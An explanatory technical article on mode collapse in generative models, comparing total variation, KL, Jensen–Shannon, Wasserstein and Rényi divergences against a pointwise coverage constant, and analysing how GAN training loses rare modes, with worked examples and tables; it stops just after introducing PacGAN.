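# Mode collapse in generative models, and whether every part of the data can be guaranteed coverage

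## What it means for a generative model to cover its data

A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs or sentences, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The usual mathematical account treats the examples as draws from an unknown data distribution P, where p(x) is the probability of an item x or, for continuous data such as images, the probability density there. The trained model, called the generator, is also a distribution, G, with probability or density g(x). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as a search, among the distributions a given network can represent, for the one with the smallest discrepancy from P, as estimated from the examples. A generator covers its data when every kind of thing that P produces also appears reasonably often in the output of G.

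Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, added 100 pictures of the handwritten digit "1" to the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A mode is a region where data concentrate, and the "1"s form their own mode because they look nothing like the clothes. It is a rare mode, with a share w of about 0.17% of the images. A generator that matched the mixture would produce about 1,500 "1"s in every 900,000 images. When Zhong and colleagues drew 900,000 images from a single generator of a common type, a classifier labelled 13 of them as "1"s, and on inspection none of the 13 looked like one. The same generator spread its output fairly evenly over the ten classes of clothing.

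### How models produce a sample, and which can report g(x)

Four families of model matter most for coverage.

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) draws a vector of random noise and turns it into a sample in one pass through a network, whose training pits it against a second network, the discriminator, that classifies samples as real or generated.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a short random code from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and its decoder network converts the code into a distribution over outputs, from which the sample comes.
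- A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps.
- A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it.

Only some of these models can compute g(x) for a given item. A language model can do so exactly by multiplying its token probabilities. A VAE gives a lower bound on log g(x), called the evidence lower bound. A diffusion model gives a similar bound, and *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) notes that an exact calculation through a differential equation is also possible but cumbersome. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) points out that there is no efficient way to compute g(x) explicitly for a GAN, so its coverage has to be estimated from samples.

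### Failures with similar names

A generator has mode collapse if it gives some modes far less probability than they have in the data, or if it varies too little within a mode. This is called mode dropping when a whole mode is missing or almost missing, as the "1"s were. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) gives an example in which the data are sports cars and pickup trucks, and a model that drops a mode generates no trucks.

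A model can also generate samples from a mode with too little variety, such as trucks that all look nearly the same. This is a different failure from missing the mode. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) trace low variety to a generator that maps many different noise vectors to almost the same output, and they show that fixing one failure need not fix the other. On a toy mixture of Gaussian clusters, a plain GAN missed clusters. Adding a gradient penalty, a common way to stabilise training, greatly reduced this problem, but the samples inside each cluster stayed tightly bunched.

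The terminology is not settled. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new coverage metric, uses "mode dropping" for regions where the generator produces some samples but too few, and "mode collapse" for regions where it produces too many. Results reported under the same term in different papers may therefore measure different things.

Three further problems are easy to confuse with mode collapse.

A generator can assign probability where the data distribution has none. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on images that held at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon each, and some of its outputs contained the same shape twice. They call the mechanism mode interpolation, in which the model generates points between two nearby modes, where the data density p(x) is zero or vanishingly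 small. A model can generate such samples and still reach every mode.

A model memorises when it reproduces its training examples. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates novelty, which means that samples are not copies, from fidelity, which means that they match the true distribution. Copying the training data gives high fidelity but no novelty, and pure noise does the opposite. A model that memorised the clothing mixture could return all 100 "1"s in the right proportion, so it would show no mode collapse on the training set.

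*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines **model collapse** as the decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Its severity is disputed. The 2026 review holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can trigger it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term's conflicting uses, reports mathematical results in which the expected error grows without limit if synthetic data replace the real data at each step, but stays bounded if they accumulate alongside the real data. Model collapse can lead to lost modes, but a model can also lose modes without it, as did the GAN that failed to draw "1"s after training only on real images.

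### Five measures of mismatch

Suppose the data take only three values, A, B and C, with probabilities P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and a trained generator produces them with probabilities G = (0.92, 0.0799, 0.0001). The generator is close on A and B but gives C a hundredth of its true probability. The table shows the calculations for most of the quantities below. All logarithms are natural.

| Outcome | p | g | Gap between p and g | p·ln(p/g) | g·ln(g/p) | g/p |
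|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0200 | −0.0198 | 0.0202 | 1.022 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0799 | 0.0101 | 0.0107 | −0.0095 | 0.888 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0461 | −0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0370 | 0.0102 | |

**Total variation (TV)** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G give to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the gaps:

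TV(P, G) = max over sets S of |P(S) − G(S)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − g(x)|

The total variation distance between P and G lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.02, so the probabilities P and G assign to any event differ by at most two percentage points.

**Forward KL**, one of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, is an average taken over real data:

KL(P||G) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/g(x))

Forward KL measures how much, on average and on a log scale, G understates the probability of a real item. In the example, it is 0.0370. Outcome C alone adds 0.0461, more than the total, because the term for A is negative. If G gave C a probability of exactly zero, forward KL would be infinite. Maximum likelihood chooses the generator that gives the training data the highest average log-probability. In the limit of unlimited data, this minimises forward KL, because the part of the formula that involves only p does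 not depend on G.

**Reverse KL** swaps the roles and averages over what the generator produces:

KL(G||P) = Σ g(x) log (g(x)/p(x))

Reverse KL here is 0.0102. Outcome C contributes only −0.0005, because reverse KL is an average over G's output and G almost never produces C. Reverse KL is infinite when G produces something that P never does.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS)** compares both distributions with their midpoint M = ½(P + G):

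JS(P, G) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(G||M)

The midpoint gives some probability to everything that either distribution can produce, so JS is always finite. It reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.693), when P and G do not overlap. In the example it is 0.0034. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) omits the two factors of ½ from the formula, but the value of log 2 it gives for non-overlapping distributions is correct only with them.

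**Wasserstein distance** treats probability as earth to be shovelled from one pile to another:

W(P, G) = min over transport plans of the average of ‖x − y‖

A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each point y of G to each point x of P, and W is the smallest average distance that any plan achieves. Unlike the other four measures, W therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If every pair of outcomes is 1 apart, W equals total variation, as *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) recalls, so W is again 0.02 in the example. If A, B and C are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the optimal plan moves 0.0101 from A to B and 0.0099 from A to C, so W is 0.0299. Moving C to position 10 raises W to 0.1091, though the probabilities are unchanged.

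The difference matters most when P and G do not overlap. In an example from *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), one distribution sits entirely at 0 and the other entirely at 10, so W is 10. Total variation (TV) is 1 and JS is log 2, and both would keep those values for any nonzero gap. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, on compact spaces, if either KL divergence shrinks to zero along a sequence of generators, so do TV and JS, and if those shrink to zero, so does W. The reverse implications do not hold.

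### Pointwise coverage

Each of the five is a global distance, one number that sums or averages the mismatch over the whole space. Zhong and colleagues proposed a condition that must hold everywhere separately:

g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) at every x

for a fixed constant ψ between 0 and 1. This is pointwise coverage, and the largest ψ for which it holds is the coverage constant. With finitely many outcomes the constant is just the smallest ratio g/p. In the example the ratios are 1.022, 0.888 and 0.010, so ψ = 0.01. In a million draws P would yield about 10,000 Cs, and G about 100. A constant of 1 forces G to equal P, because both must add up to one. A constant of 0 means that no fixed fraction holds everywhere.

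They defined coverage at single points because "mode" is a vague word. Which items belong together depends on the distance used to cluster them, and people can reasonably disagree about whether sneakers and ankle boots are one mode or two. Summing the pointwise inequality over all the points in any set S gives G(S) ≥ ψ·P(S), so every set gets at least a fraction ψ of its true probability, however the modes are defined. If the proportions of the clothing mixture are the true ones, a generator with ψ = ¼ would produce a "1" at least once in about 2,400 images on average, and slanted "1"s at no less than a quarter of their true frequency, even if nobody had listed slanted "1"s as a category.

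There is an equivalent way to write the condition that shows both its strength and its limits. Pointwise coverage holds with constant ψ exactly when

G = ψ·P + (1 − ψ)·R

for some distribution R. The generator behaves as if it drew from the true distribution with probability ψ and from R the rest of the time. In the three-outcome example R is about (0.920, 0.080, 0): one time in a hundred G acts like P, and otherwise it never produces C. Since nothing restricts R, a generator with ψ = ½ could spend half its output on invented samples and still satisfy the condition. Coverage is a promise about what is present, and fidelity needs a separate check.

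The decomposition also gives bounds on the global distances in terms of ψ. Only the R part can differ from P, so total variation is at most 1 − ψ, a bound that Zhong and colleagues prove directly from the inequality. Forward KL is at most log(1/ψ), because the ratio p/g never exceeds 1/ψ. Good pointwise coverage therefore guarantees that both distances are small. The converse is false, since the example has a total variation of only 0.02 but a coverage constant of 0.01.

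Coverage also depends on the choice of P. A model that returns only its training images, each equally often, has ψ = 1 when P is the distribution of the training set. The same model has ψ = 0 when P is the distribution of all possible "1"s and all possible clothes, because it gives no probability to images outside the training set.

The usual training methods reduce a global distance, or a stand-in for one, and none of them targets ψ. Zhong and colleagues built an algorithm that does, by training a mixture of generators. How much coverage does each of the usual methods achieve while reducing its own distance? And can anyone with only a finite number of examples guarantee g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) at every point, including points that are not among the examples?

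## Why a small overall distance can hide a missing mode

In the simplest form of mode dropping, a generator G never produces one mode of the data distribution P but copies everything else in the right proportions. If the missing mode has weight w, G must make every remaining item slightly too often because probabilities add up to one, so g(x) = p(x)/(1 − w) outside the missing mode and g(x) = 0 inside it. A short calculation gives the exact value of each of the five global distances between P and G.

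### The cost of a dropped mode

Total variation, both KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) belong to one family, the f-divergences. Each has the form

D = Σ p(x) · f(g(x)/p(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. An f-divergence is therefore an average over the data of a penalty that depends only on the ratio g/p. With a dropped mode the ratio takes two values, 0 on a share w of the data and 1/(1 − w) on the rest, so the average is

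w · f(0) + (1 − w) · f(1/(1 − w))

The first term comes from the missing mode, and the second comes from overproducing everything else. Unless f(0) is infinite, both terms approach zero as the mode gets rarer.

- For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1|. Each term comes to w/2, and the total is w.
- For reverse KL, f(t) = t ln t, so f(0) = 0. The missing mode adds nothing to the sum, and the whole cost, −ln(1 − w), comes from overproducing the rest. For small w this is about w.
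- For JS, f(0) = ½ ln 2. The total is never more than w ln 2, and for small w it is about half that.
- For forward KL, f(t) = −ln t, and f(0) is infinite.

| Weight of the dropped mode | Total variation | Reverse KL | JS | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0035 | infinite |
| 0.17% (the "1"s among the clothes) | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 | infinite |

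A generator that produces two equally common classes in the ratio 51 to 49 also has a total variation of 0.01. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) explains that total variation depends only on the total size of the gaps, not on how they are spread over the outcomes. Reverse KL does separate the two cases, at about 0.0002 for the 51/49 split and 0.01 for the dropped mode, but 0.01 is still small.

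Wasserstein distance is not an f-divergence, because it depends on where the outcomes lie. P and G differ by w times the difference between the dropped mode and the kept data, so W is exactly w times the Wasserstein distance between those two. This is at least w times the distance from the dropped mode to the nearest kept mode. It can be much larger, because G overproduces all the kept data by the same factor, so probability has to move to the dropped mode from all of it. Suppose G puts half its output at 0 and half at 100, and misses a 1% mode at position 1. The nearest kept mode is 1 away, which gives a lower bound of 0.01. The actual Wasserstein distance is 0.5, because half of the missing probability has to come from 100.

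### One Gaussian in place of three

Few generators give a mode a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite forward KL in the table is an extreme case. Zhong and colleagues opened their paper with a softer one. Write N(m, 1) for a bell curve centred at m with standard deviation 1. The data are

P = 0.9·N(0, 1) + 0.05·N(10, 1) + 0.05·N(−10, 1)

and the generator is the single bell curve N(0, 1). Total variation is about 0.1. Reverse KL is 0.105 in natural-log units (nats), or 0.15 bits. About 10% of the data lie between 6 and 14 units from the centre, on one side or the other. The generator puts about two samples in a billion there.

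The paper's figure leaves out forward KL, which is about 4.6 nats. Near a side mode, ln(p/g) averages ln 0.05 + 50, or about 47, because the generator's density is very low ten standard deviations from its center. The side modes make up a tenth of the data and contribute 4.7, and the central mode subtracts 0.1. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Zhong and colleagues objected on this ground to a claim in the submitted appendix about which generator KL would select. The reviewer calculated a forward KL of 4.6 for N(0, 1) and 0.36 for a generator that covers all three modes with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and concluded that forward KL would select the covering generator. Both values fit the three-mode data above. The table extends the comparison to the other distances.

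| | Single Gaussian N(0, 1) | Three modes, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| JS | 0.036 | 0.102 |
| Wasserstein | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| Forward KL | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Coverage constant ψ | 0 | 0.56 |

Four of the five global distances are smaller for the generator that misses a tenth of the data. The exception is forward KL, so the general complaint that KL is insensitive to rare modes is right only about reverse KL. If these were the only two generators to choose from, a GAN with an ideal discriminator would end up with the single Gaussian because it reduces JS, while maximum likelihood would end up with the covering mixture because it reduces forward KL.

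However, forward KL does not always favor the generator that covers every mode. In a second example, in the published appendix, Zhong and colleagues cut the side modes to 1% each and compare N(0, 1) with a generator that puts nearly equal weights on the three modes. Forward KL is lower for the single Gaussian (1.28 bits) than for the covering generator (1.40 bits).

These conflicts arise only when the generator family does not contain P. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge pointed out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that most training objectives lead to the same answer when the model is correct and data are unlimited. They then fitted one round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimizing JS produced a fit that matched one mode well and ignored other parts of the data. Minimizing forward KL produced a fit that gave no data point an extremely small probability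 but put a lot of probability where there were no data.

### What a small forward KL guarantees

An infinite penalty for assigning zero probability does not imply a large penalty for assigning a tiny one. Suppose a trained generator G has KL(P||G) ≤ ε, and let S be any set of outcomes, such as a rare mode, with P(S) = w and G(S) = q. We want to know how small q can be.

Grouping outcomes together never increases a KL divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Grouping everything into "in S" and "not in S" therefore gives

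w ln(w/q) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε

The second term is smallest when q = 0, and even then it is no lower than −w. So w ln(w/q) ≤ ε + w, and rearranging gives

q ≥ w · exp(−1 − ε/w)

The guarantee for a mode depends on the ratio ε/w, where w is the mode's share of the data. With ε = 0.1, a mode that holds 20% of the data keeps at least 0.22 of its true share, but a mode that holds 1% is only guaranteed to keep 0.00002 of its share. In a million samples, that minimum is about 0.2 expected appearances instead of 10,000.

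The bound is somewhat loose for the common mode (w = 0.2), where solving the inequality exactly gives a worst case of about 0.33 of the true share. For the 1% mode, the bound is almost exact. A generator can reach the worst case by copying P perfectly inside S and outside S and getting only the total weight of S wrong, because the inequality then holds with equality. A generator with a forward KL of 0.1 can therefore almost never produce the 1% mode.

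Jain, Radhakrishnan and Sen (2007), in *A theorem about relative entropy of quantum states*, derive a guarantee of the same form, without explicit constants, on the way to a result in quantum information. Their classical "substate theorem" also describes the structure of G. If forward KL is at most c bits, then for any r > 1

G = α·P′ + (1 − α)·P″, with α = (r − 1)/(r · 2^(r(c+1)))

where P′ is P with at most a fraction 1/r of its probability removed and the rest scaled back up. For ε = 0.1 nats (0.144 bits) and r = 10, α is about 0.0003. The generator acts like a trimmed copy of the data at least three times in ten thousand, and the trimming can take out up to a tenth of the data. A 1% mode fits easily inside that tenth.

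The other distances guarantee less. If total variation is at most τ, then G(S) is at least w − τ, which guarantees no coverage of any set with a share below τ. If reverse KL is at most 0.1, G may still completely omit a mode with up to 9.5% of the data.

For images, the guarantee from forward KL is also usually too weak to be useful. Theis and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. If one model's log-likelihood is 1,000 nats lower than another's, its forward KL is at least 1,000, and the guaranteed share for a 1% mode is exp(−100,001). The model may still cover the mode, because most of those nats may come from fine texture spread over every image, and we can't tell from the total where they come from.

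### Pointwise coverage as the strictest distance

Pointwise coverage, g(x) ≥ ψ·p(x) at every x, rules out this kind of hiding. Its equivalence with the decomposition G = ψ·P + (1 − ψ)·R, stated in the previous section, has a short proof. If the inequality holds with ψ < 1, define

r(x) = (g(x) − ψ·p(x)) / (1 − ψ)

The numerator is never negative and sums to 1 − ψ, so r is a probability distribution. Conversely, if the decomposition holds, g(x) is at least ψ·p(x), because r(x) is never negative.

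The bounds from the previous section, TV ≤ 1 − ψ and forward KL ≤ ln(1/ψ), become equalities when R and P do not overlap. Reverse KL has no such bound, and it is infinite whenever R produces something that P never does.

The coverage constant also has a place among the classical distances. For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P||G) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ p(x)^α · g(x)^(1−α)

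van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that it never decreases as the order rises. At order 1, taken as a limit, it is forward KL. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest value of p/g, which is ln(1/ψ). Raising the order gives more and more weight to the points where G falls furthest short. In the three-outcome example from the previous section, where the generator gave outcome C a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the values are:

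| Order | ½ | 1 (forward KL) | 2 | 10 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖G) | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.68 | 4.09 | 4.61 |

The last entry is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so ψ = exp(−4.61) ≈ 0.01. When compressing data from P, a code designed for G uses ln(p/g) more nats on item x than a code designed for P. Forward KL is the average excess, and ln(1/ψ) is the largest.

A bound on the measure at the top of this ladder also bounds every measure below it. For example, forward KL bounds total variation through Pinsker's inequality (2·TV² ≤ forward KL). A bound on a lower measure does not guarantee a bound on a higher one. If the data are uniform over 1,000 items and the generator is uniform over 999 of them, total variation is 0.001 and ψ is 0. Gibbs and Su give the general form of this example for the separation distance, which is the largest value of 1 − g/p and comes from the study of how fast random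 processes settle down. (They list the two distributions in the reverse order, which would give a small separation under their own definition.) The separation distance is exactly 1 − ψ, so the quantity that Zhong and colleagues set out to control was already familiar in probability theory. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states that the separation distance and the Rényi divergence of infinite order determine each other.

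The direction of the divergence still matters at infinite order. If a generator G drops a mode of probability w and copies the rest of P, van Erven and Harremoës's first example implies that the reverse divergence D_α(G||P) equals −ln(1 − w) at every order α. This value is tiny for a rare mode, even at infinite order, because D_∞(G||P) measures only the largest factor by which G overproduces any part of the data, and G overproduces nothing by much.

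### Full coverage with mostly useless samples

Because nothing restricts R, most of a generator's output can be junk, and an argument that Theis and colleagues took from van den Oord and Dambre, also from 2015, shows how far this can go. Mix an excellent model p, with weight 0.01, and a terrible model q such as white noise, with weight 0.99. Of the samples, 99% are noise. For any image x, though,

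ln[0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)] ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

so the log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 colour values, that is about 0.0015 nats per value. Against differences of thousands of nats between models, nobody would notice it.

If the excellent model is P itself, the mixture has a ψ of at least 0.01 and a forward KL of at most 4.61 nats. Both bounds are nearly exact when noise almost never resembles data. By coincidence, the single Gaussian that misses both side modes also has a forward KL of 4.61 nats. The Gaussian produces almost only realistic samples but misses a tenth of the data, while the mixture covers all of the data but produces almost nothing realistic. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data* (2021) repeats the noise argument to make the point that a likelihood score does not help diagnose which kind of failure a model has.

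Theis and colleagues also considered the case where q returns near-copies of training images instead of noise. Then 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood again changes by at most 4.61 nats. Sample quality and likelihood are therefore largely independent in high dimensions.

A generator with good coverage and poor samples can still be useful. Theis and colleagues show that the noise mixture would classify images almost as well as the excellent model alone, because the excellent model gives any real image a so much higher probability than the noise does that its prediction dominates. In principle, the samples can also be repaired. Anyone who could compute the ratio p/g could keep each sample x with probability ψ·p(x)/g(x) and discard the rest. The kept samples would follow P exactly, and each would take 1/ψ draws on average, which is 100 in the noise example. If a generator never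 produces some mode, ψ is 0 and the procedure keeps nothing.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem et al., 2018) measures the two demands with a pair of numbers. A generator has precision a at recall b if some common distribution μ makes up a share b of P and a share a of G. At full recall, b = 1, μ must equal P, so G = a·P + (1 − a)·R for some distribution R. The coverage constant is therefore the highest precision possible at full recall. The generator that drops a mode of weight w has precision 1 at recall 1 − w, and the noise mixture has precision of about 0.01 at recall 1.

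Plotting every attainable pair of precision and recall gives a curve, and total variation (TV) determines the point where both equal 1 − TV. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Precision-Recall Divergence* (2023) expresses f-divergences as weighted combinations of divergences taken along this curve. An f-divergence therefore summarizes all the trade-offs in one number, while ψ is the value at one end of the curve.

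Many published recall scores also concern an end of the curve, but the other end. They estimate the extreme recall, which is the largest recall available at any precision, however low. It equals the share of P lying where G has any probability. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) warn in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* that the extreme precision and the extreme recall can both equal 1 for entirely different distributions that share a support. For the three-mode data, N(0, 1) has an extreme recall of 1 because a bell curve is positive everywhere, yet it puts only about two samples in a billion where a tenth of the data lie.

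## Adversarial training: what the discriminator can and cannot see

A GAN learns without ever computing g(x). Its training signal comes from the discriminator D, which takes an item x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, high for items that look real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(G, D) = E_P[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_P is an average over real data and E_G is an average over generated samples. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it.

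### One training step

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of noise vectors, and run the generator on the noise to get a batch of fakes.
2. Score both batches with the discriminator, and change its weights slightly in the direction that increases V.
3. Run the generator on fresh noise, score the results, and change the generator's weights slightly in the direction that raises the scores.

As written, step 3 lowers log(1 − D(x)) on the fakes. Many implementations raise log D(x) instead, because log(1 − D(x)) gives almost no gradient when D(x) is close to 0, as it usually is early in training.

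Only the second average in V depends on the generator, and it runs over generated samples. Real images influence the generator only through the discriminator's weights. If the generator produces nothing near some mode, it receives no gradient from that region. It moves toward the missing mode only if the discriminator's gradient at its existing samples happens to point that way.

### The ideal discriminator

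Suppose the discriminator could be any function at all. Then we can choose D(x) separately at each x to maximize

p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative p/D − g/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

Substituting it back gives

V(G, D*) = 2·JS(P, G) − 2 log 2

so a generator trained against an ideal discriminator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The lowest possible value is −2 log 2, about −1.386, and V reaches it only when G = P.

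The ideal discriminator also determines coverage at every point, because g(x)/p(x) = 1/D*(x) − 1. In the three-outcome example, where G gives outcome C a hundredth of its true probability, D* is 0.99 at C. Zhong and colleagues use this formula to estimate which data points a trained generator underrepresents. Ordinary GAN training instead combines all the ratios into one average.

A Wasserstein GAN changes two things. In the general form that Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, set out, the logarithm in V becomes some other function φ. The Wasserstein version uses φ(t) = t and allows only discriminators that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that D(x) and D(y) differ by no more than the distance between x and y. The best such discriminator attains

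max over D of E_P[D(x)] − E_G[D(x)] = W(P, G)

which is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose all the data are at 10 and all the fakes at 0. Then D(x) = x is optimal, and its slope of 1 moves every fake toward the data. The classic ideal discriminator is 0 at the fakes and 1 at the data, but nothing fixes its slope at the fakes, so the generator may get no direction at all.

### Modes that cost too little

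Even with an ideal discriminator, missing a rare mode barely changes the objective V. Dropping a 1% mode raises it from −1.386 to about −1.379. Training also estimates V from small batches, which often contain no examples of a rare mode. When "1"s make up 0.17% of the clothing mixture, a batch of 64 real images contains none about 90% of the time. The Wasserstein penalty for missing a mode also shrinks with the mode's weight.

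### A discriminator of limited size

In practice, a discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, k. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance as the most that any such discriminator can raise V above its value for identical distributions. They prove that a generator with finitely many outputs can make this distance small.

Draw n examples from P, and let the generator produce exactly those n examples, each equally often. Assume that φ takes values between −Δ and Δ and changes at a rate of at most L_φ, and that D changes at a rate of at most L as its parameters change. (The plain logarithm is unbounded, so the theorem covers the slightly modified logarithm that many implementations use.) There is a universal constant c such that if

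n ≥ c · k · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · k/η) / η²

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−k) no discriminator in the family can distinguish this generator from P by more than η. Ignoring logarithms, a support of about k/η² points is enough.

The proof relies on counting discriminators. For any one discriminator, the average score over n random examples is close to the true average, and the chance of an error larger than η falls exponentially in n·η². Discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of about (L · L_φ · k/η)^k of them can represent the whole family. Once n·η² exceeds the logarithm of the grid size, the averages are accurate for every discriminator in the family. More training data does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

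For a discriminator with 4 million parameters and η = 0.1, k/η² is 400 million. The theorem guarantees that a support of that many images is enough to pass the discriminator. Smaller supports may pass too, but the theorem does not predict that GANs collapse to a handful of outputs. Arora and Zhang's follow-up test, which looks for near-duplicates among generated images, found that real GANs do lack diversity.

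The generator in the theorem also isn't missing any sizeable mode. Its n examples are random draws from P, so they include a 1% mode about n/100 times. What it lacks is variety, and its coverage constant ψ for a continuous P is 0. Whether a whole mode can vanish depends on whether some discriminator in the family can recognize it. If one can output 1 inside a mode S of weight w and 0 elsewhere, then with φ(t) = t a neural net distance of at most η implies

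G(S) ≥ w − η

This is the same subtractive guarantee that total variation gives, so it is worthless for any mode with a share below η.

Arora and colleagues show that trying to fix this with a much larger discriminator creates a different problem. They take a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that typical points are about 1 from the center, and compare it with a sample of its own points. For any sample of polynomial size, the JS divergence between the two is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. An unlimited discriminator working from samples would therefore rate a perfect generator as badly wrong, and a generator that memorized the training set as nearly perfect. The neural net distance avoids this problem because its value on a moderate number of samples is close to its true value. A limited discriminator makes learning from data possible by ignoring differences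 that coverage depends on.

Collapse of this kind can even be a stable end point of training. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of roughly k/η² generators, each producing almost a single point, forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere, in which neither side can gain more than η by changing. A single larger network can imitate the mixture by using part of its noise to choose a component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, restates this result and draws the same conclusion, that a small distance can mean either that G is close to P or only that the discriminator family is too weak to tell them apart.

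Bai, Ma and Risteski argued in 2018 that a proper balance between the generator and discriminator families permits both learning from finite data and diversity, according to *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020).

### Alternating updates

The two causes above would remain even if training always found the best generator. In practice, training alternates small updates to the generator and discriminator, which can lose modes that the best generator would cover.

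For a fixed discriminator, the generator that lowers V the most puts all its output on the single point with the highest score. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each generator update as a partial collapse toward one point. The discriminator then lowers the score there, a different point becomes the highest-scoring one, and the generator's output moves toward it. Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. Its output rotated from cluster to cluster and never put significant probability on more than one at a time, although the distribution that minimizes the JS divergence covers all eight.

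Unrolling counters mode collapse by computing K future discriminator updates before each generator update and differentiating through them. This adds a term to the generator's gradient for how the discriminator would respond, which makes the generator less likely to concentrate on one point. With ten unrolling steps, the same GAN quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters.

Sun and colleagues found a related problem that doesn't involve cycling. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs, had proved that the ideal objective is convex in the generator's density, so it has no bad local minimum. But Sun and colleagues point out that a generator moves samples instead of adjusting a density, and a sample must travel through the space between modes. They worked out the case of two data points and two generated points, with an ideal discriminator at every stage. The paired loss in the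 last column is explained below.

| Position of the two generated points | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a data point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a data point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Both on the same data point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on each data point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The standard loss is −0.477 when both generated points are on the same data point. To reach the perfect arrangement, with one on each data point, the generator has to move one generated point away, and the loss rises to −0.347 on the way. The collapsed arrangement is therefore a local minimum. With n distinct data points there are n^n − n! such minima, one for every arrangement that puts all the generated points on data points but uses some data point more than once. For ten data points that is almost 10 billion.

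The paired loss scores each fake relative to a real example:

average of h(f(x_i) − f(y_i)), with h(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

where f is the discriminator's raw score, x_i is a real example and y_i is a fake. A standard discriminator can separate all the fakes from all the real data with one boundary, and fakes that gather just past the boundary do well. Pairing makes each fake's score depend on a particular real example. Sun and colleagues prove that under this loss every arrangement has a continuous path to the perfect one along which the loss never rises. They caution that gradient descent may not find the path.

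They also trained real networks on 100 points from two clusters. The standard GAN's discriminator loss settled near 0.48, the value the theory gives for collapse, and at step 2,800 the discriminator's scores at the two clusters were close to the predicted ⅓ and 1. The paired version escaped collapse in about 800 steps, roughly three times faster than the standard GAN. Both escaped faster with wider networks.

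The experiments on imbalanced data are the most relevant to rare modes. When the clusters or digit classes had unequal weights, the standard GAN collapsed, while the paired GAN produced proportions similar to the true ones. The advantage was less consistent on ordinary images. These were scored by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a common measure that compares feature statistics of real and generated images. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the FID of a plain convolutional network from 49.1 to 33.8. With spectral normalization, which limits how steep the discriminator can be, the scores with and without pairing differed by only 0.9 (28.1 against 27.2).

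### Several samples at once

A single image is weak evidence of mode collapse, because a collapsed generator can still produce realistic images. Collapse is easier to detect in a group of samples, so *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) has the discriminator classify m samples together, all real or all fake. This method, called packing, enlarges only the discriminator's input layer and leaves the generator and the loss unchanged.

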